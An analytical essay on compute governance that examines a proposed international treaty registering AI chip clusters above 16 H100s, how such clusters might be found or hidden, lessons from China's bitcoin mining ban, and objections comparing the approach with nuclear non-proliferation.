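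Controls on training chips can delay the publication of weights like these and reduce the number of developers with a frontier model to publish. Once the weights are published, anyone who has two servers and knows how to run them can have the capability. Publication by a single developer in any country is enough, and OpenAI and Meta have published weights as well as Chinese developers.

### What control over inference still does

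One copy of a model running on two servers can serve a small group. Serving millions of people, or running thousands of automated programmers day and night, takes many copies. DeepSeek plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 80,000 H100-equivalents for inference, which would match the computing power of 5,000 such pairs of servers.

DeepSeek trains its models with remarkably little compute but already can't serve all its customers. In October 2026 its servers were unreachable for about five hours, and some experts blamed a shortage of compute, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. Slowdowns had become more common in the preceding months. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that the company "cannot buy the compute it needs" and expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2027 or 2028.

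Limits on large clusters therefore still restrict how much an actor can do with a model, including how much money it can earn and how many research tasks it can run at once. They also slow development of the next model, because reinforcement learning is mostly inference.

Efficiency also weakens this control. For each token of a conversation, V4.1-Flash permanently keeps 890 bytes in the chips' fast memory, a quarter of what V4-Flash needed. A million-token conversation takes up less than a gigabyte, so the same chips can serve more users. But lower prices also increase use, and DeepSeek's outage came a month after it introduced this model at a steep discount.

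Limiting how many copies of a model an actor can run gives little protection against harms that need only one copy. If a model could help a small group make a weapon, the group would need perhaps a few thousand answers, which two servers could produce in a day.

Any company or government can now train a model like the best open ones of late 2025 if it can rent about 1,300 H100s for 100 days, hire engineers able to reproduce published methods, and pay for experiments as well as the final run, which costs $7 million to $18 million. A Chinese company could do it in about six months without exceeding the US limit on what it may rent from one data centre. Running or adapting a published model takes one or two people with the right skills and about 16 H100s, which almost any company, university or criminal group could afford for at least a few weeks.

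## A proposed treaty that would register clusters above 16 chips

The strictest detailed proposal for controlling compute would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s, enough to run a leading open model, but would put every larger cluster on an international register. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* as a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. They work at MIRI and think that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, could well cause human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods. They want to halt progress towards it until researchers can make it safe, which might take decades.

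*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed the same basic idea, a worldwide moratorium that drew on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Either proposed treaty would have to stop everyone, so it would work only if hardly any chips went missing.

### What the treaty would ban

The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its Executive Council, where each could veto any decision. A technical body under the council would keep the register and coordinate inspections. The rules for training depend on the amount of compute:

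| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed | Up to 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴, new model | Approval and monitoring | 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴, new model | Banned | More than 2 years |
| Above 10²³, further training of an existing model | Banned | More than 73 days |

Before training in the monitored range, a developer would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods from an approved list. The technical body could pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities, and could also make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

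Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above that limit by mid-2025. They set it low partly because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and partly to leave a margin for better training methods. Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models.

The limit on further training is lower because developers have already published the weights of many powerful models. A treaty can't recall those weights, so it can only try to stop people from substantially improving the models. Adapting the Llama model for Singapore's SEA-LION project took 8.4 × 10²² FLOP by the usual approximation, which is just within the limit but would have required approval.

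### Why the line is at 16 chips

The register would cover any set of chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips would count as one set if they were in the same place, if the links between their servers carried more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they worked on a job together.

Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed. Sixteen H100s then do

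16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second.

At that speed they reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. With the 16-bit arithmetic and 40% efficiency assumed earlier for other runs, reaching 10²⁴ would take five years.

The 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. With servers and networking, the price is about $800,000, based on Rahman's cost estimates. Very few individuals own that much hardware, so the threshold would spare hobbyists. Scher and colleagues accept that it might have to fall to eight chips, but each reduction would give inspectors more clusters to find, and smaller ones.

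The 16-chip threshold is poorly matched to the limit on further training. Sixteen H100s can reach that limit, 10²³ FLOP, in 73 days, so an owner could break it on a cluster that nobody had to register. A lot of useful post-training also takes far less compute than the limit allows. DeepSeek's post-training of V3 took about 5,000 chip-hours, or roughly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below even the monitored range.

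### Finding the clusters

The treaty text gives each country 120 days to find its clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are, with inspectors on site. Owners of small clusters would send their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely. An appendix sets out a slower timetable that starts with the largest clusters:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
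|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a prohibited run. If the authorities met every deadline, someone who started secretly on the first day would therefore barely have time to finish.

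Governments might not be able to find small clusters. Scher and colleagues consider clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. A hundred H100s draw about 140 kilowatts, which doesn't stand out in an electricity company's records. Governments would have to rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, payments for surrendered chips, and informants. Location checks would help only with chips whose owners had installed the firmware.

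Nobody has a good count of the chips in small clusters. The five largest US owners had 71% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, which leaves about 5.8 million for everyone else. Much of that is in very large sites, such as xAI's, so small clusters probably hold far less. If clusters of 16 to 100 chips held 1% of the world stock, governments would have to find between 2,000 and 12,500 sites. If they missed a tenth of those chips, that would leave 20,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about seventy runs of 10²⁴ FLOP if somebody could bring them together.

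The treaty also counts chips made for other purposes that can do the same work, so it covers gaming graphics cards. Measured by TPP, Nvidia's RTX 4090 is about a third of an H100, so 48 of them would reach the treaty's threshold of 16 H100s. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, most of them much slower than the 4090. If 100 million were in use, each with a sixteenth of an H100's speed, they would add up to about 6 million H100-equivalents. This is a rough guess, but it suggests gamers might own as much raw computing power as all the owners of AI chips outside the top five.

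Most gaming cards have too little memory to be useful for a large training run, a limit that also applies to training over the internet. A warehouse full of the fastest cards would be a more realistic problem. The treaty asks governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales, which, according to the commentary, means sales above one H100-equivalent. Sales of single gaming cards would fall below that threshold.

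### China's ban on bitcoin mining

China has already tried to shut down Bitcoin mining computers scattered across the country. These specialised machines compete to add entries to a public ledger and earn coins for their owners. In May 2021 the government called for a crackdown, and provinces closed mining sites over the following weeks.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that China's share of the world's mining fell from about three-quarters in September 2019 to 44% in May 2021. Its estimate was zero for July and August 2021 and 22% for September.

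Neither the zero nor the sudden recovery is believable. Cambridge's data covered only part of the network because it came from a few mining pools, groups of miners who combine their machines and share the rewards. The pools located miners by internet address, which a miner can disguise. Cambridge suggested that some Chinese miners had hidden behind foreign addresses that summer and had later grown more confident.

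The total amount of mining is much harder to fake, because anyone can estimate it from the public ledger. It fell by about half between May and July 2021, so a large share of China's machines did stop. By the end of the year the total had recovered, largely because owners had moved machines to countries such as the United States and Kazakhstan.

The ban's effect inside China didn't last either. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Bitcoin mining was coming back there, and cited an industry estimate that put China at about 14% of the world total. If the estimate is right, China was doing more mining than before the ban, because world mining had grown roughly sixfold since the spring of 2021, though the machines were more efficient.

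Mining is easier to hide than training. Mining machines work independently and need little bandwidth, so an owner can spread them over many buildings and switch them off at any time. The coins also start paying for the electricity immediately. Chips training one model have to exchange data for weeks or months and need more skilled staff. But a mining ban can achieve most of its purpose even if a tenth of the machines keep running, while the treaty would fail if someone used far less than a tenth of the world's AI chips for one dangerous run. China's experience is encouraging for the treaty's first ten days, when inspectors would look for large clusters, but much less so for the following two years.

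### New chips, permitted uses and research

New chips would be easier to track than old ones. Inspectors would follow the new chips from the memory and processor factories to the data centre. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty.

Inspectors would then have to check that owners weren't using registered chips for prohibited training. Running a model usually takes much less traffic between chips than training one, so slow cables could limit a cluster's ability to train models. Inspectors could also measure power use and rerun some of the jobs the owner had declared. According to Ansari, software has recognised training with 95% accuracy on cooperative cloud systems, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their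 work. Power readings alone can't distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the treaty would require the owner to turn them off.

A country that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. The Executive Council would have to agree unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. American and Chinese intelligence services would have to make up for this weakness, and the treaty explicitly gives both countries their own verification programmes.

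It would also restrict research on better training methods, distributed training, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but the arithmetic leaves them little choice. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the 16-chip line would have to fall just as fast. After three years it would be at

16 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.6 H100s,

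which is less than two RTX 4090s. At the 16-fold rate that is MIRI's median estimate, the line would be down to a single H100 after one year. Governments would soon have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

The treaty proposal estimates that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced models. Governments could interview many of them regularly and protect those who reported violations. This might work against a company that tried to hire well-known researchers in secret. It would work less well against a small group with a new idea and ordinary computers, or a state that trained its own people.

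### How governments could lose the option

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks how long a treaty of this kind will remain possible. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, describes fifteen pathways by which governments could lose the option to restrain AI. They fall into four groups:

| Group | What could go wrong | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Existing chips spread too widely, new production escapes tracking, or owners defeat the monitoring | None |
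| Training thresholds | Distributed training, better algorithms, new kinds of AI, or failed limits on research | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, including models that gain ability by running longer |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can spread by itself | All three |
| Politics | Society depends on AI, companies resist, states refuse inspections, nobody enforces the rules, or power shifts between countries | None |

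The pathways make one another worse. Hidden chips are a bigger problem when algorithms improve, because fewer chips are then needed to train a dangerous model. Looking for small clusters requires more intrusive inspections, which states are more likely to refuse, and a refusal makes hidden chips harder to find. Barnett judges that eight of the fifteen pathways could lead directly to someone training a catastrophically dangerous model. If that happened, governments would have to control inference as well as training.

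Deleting the model would not solve this, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and saves many earlier versions.

The ratings are Barnett's judgements rather than measurements. They are convincing for algorithms and published models, since nobody can take back a method or a file that thousands have downloaded, but less clear for hardware. Barnett rates the loss of existing chips as "difficult" to reverse, but also writes that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. If chips last about five years and governments control new production, the untracked stock should shrink by itself.

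Nobody knows in advance which chip sale or which model will be one too many, so Barnett recommends that governments act early by tracking chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated and steering small buyers towards renting. These steps would cost far less than the treaty and also help a government with more modest aims.

### Objections to the whole approach

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks governments are trying to regulate the wrong thing. *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) argues that "AI" is not a useful name for what they would control. Mueller sees what people call AI as one function of a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software. His *It's Just Distributed Computing* traces that function back to the first digital computers of the 1950s. A conference abstract for *Rethinking AI Governance* argues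 that nobody can draw a clear line between governing AI and governing this whole system, and that proposals that try are often unworkable or need "extraordinary centralizations of power".

The draft treaty gives his argument a good deal of support. Scher and colleagues admit that no bright line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. The treaty would control sales to non-members of any chip made on a 28-nanometre process or finer, including the processors in ordinary phones. It would also put inspectors in private data centres and make some computer science illegal.

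They reply that today's AI chips are easy to recognise by their large amounts of HBM and their circuits for multiplying matrices, so inspectors could mostly leave other computers alone. That is true for now, but it will stay true only if the research ban stops training methods from improving. Otherwise the controls would have to spread to ordinary computers, and Mueller's description would be accurate. In *The Myth of AGI*, Mueller also disputes that superintelligence is a realistic danger, and without that danger very little in the treaty would be justified.

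Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, would rather make society more resilient than rely on non-proliferation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse. A later essay from the institute defending their view, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, describes non-proliferation as "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". Resilience means many separate defences, such as more secure software and better preparation for epidemics. These keep working after a dangerous model has spread, whereas a treaty can fail because one developer publishes one file. Smugglers, cloud customers and open-weight developers have already got around narrower controls, so it is hard to believe that nobody would get around a much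 stricter regime.

The treaty combines several measures, including chip tracking, research limits and informants, so calling it "a single chokepoint" is a little unfair. But all of them are meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, and they offer little help once someone has trained one and copied it.

Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, will be cheap to carry out and extremely hard to defend against. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have better tools for a while. Scher and colleagues also respond to the charge that the treaty would encourage authoritarian government, arguing that without the treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence.

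The two sides disagree mostly about what AI will become. If it stays a tool that people use to harm others, resilience is the better investment because it doesn't need near-perfect enforcement. If a system could outthink everyone defending against it, patched software and hospital beds would not be enough. Governments that are unsure can fund defences and also take Barnett's early steps.

### The comparison with nuclear material

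Scher and colleagues take much of their treaty from nuclear arms control. Compute should be easier to control in one respect, because its production is more concentrated. One company makes EUV machines and TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, while many countries mine uranium and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities.

Nuclear material is easier to detect than chips because uranium and plutonium are radioactive, and processing them leaves traces that inspectors can find long afterwards. A chip in storage emits nothing, and an outside observer can tell only that a running chip is using power. A thief can also make any number of copies of a stolen model, which is impossible with stolen plutonium.

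AI also has far wider civilian use than nuclear technology. Nuclear power stations are few, large and licensed, and governments were the first to develop the technology. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) notes that AI is a general-purpose technology with many more actors, particularly private companies. One AI data centre may serve a hospital, a bank and a chatbot, so an inspector there would have more kinds of activity to check than an inspector at a reactor.

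The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea withdrew and built them too. That is a fairly good record for a treaty meant to keep the number of nuclear powers small. Four exceptions would be too many for a treaty on superintelligence, since Scher and colleagues consider even one superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

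### Who supports it and who could get around it

No government is known to support such a treaty. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They suggest starting with joint declarations and secure communication channels, then moving on to trial inspections and confidential yearly reports on data centres. In April 2026 Ansari still described international proposals for governing compute as conceptual or in early negotiation. Meanwhile the United States approved the sale of nearly 880,000 AI chips to China, and the treaty would have put almost all of them under inspection.

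If the treaty came into force, a small group with $0.8 million could legally own 16 H100s and run the best published models on them. It could also break the limit on further training in under three months, with little risk of discovery. Rahman estimates that two such groups, linked over the internet, could together pass 10²⁴ FLOP within two years. A company that wanted to pass that total in 100 days would need about 290 unregistered H100s, $15 million, a 0.4-megawatt site and employees who all kept quiet. States would find it easiest to cheat because they can put chips on military sites and tell their own officials not to look. A state outside the treaty would be limited to the chips it already had or could make itself, and it would risk sanctions or an attack on its data centres.
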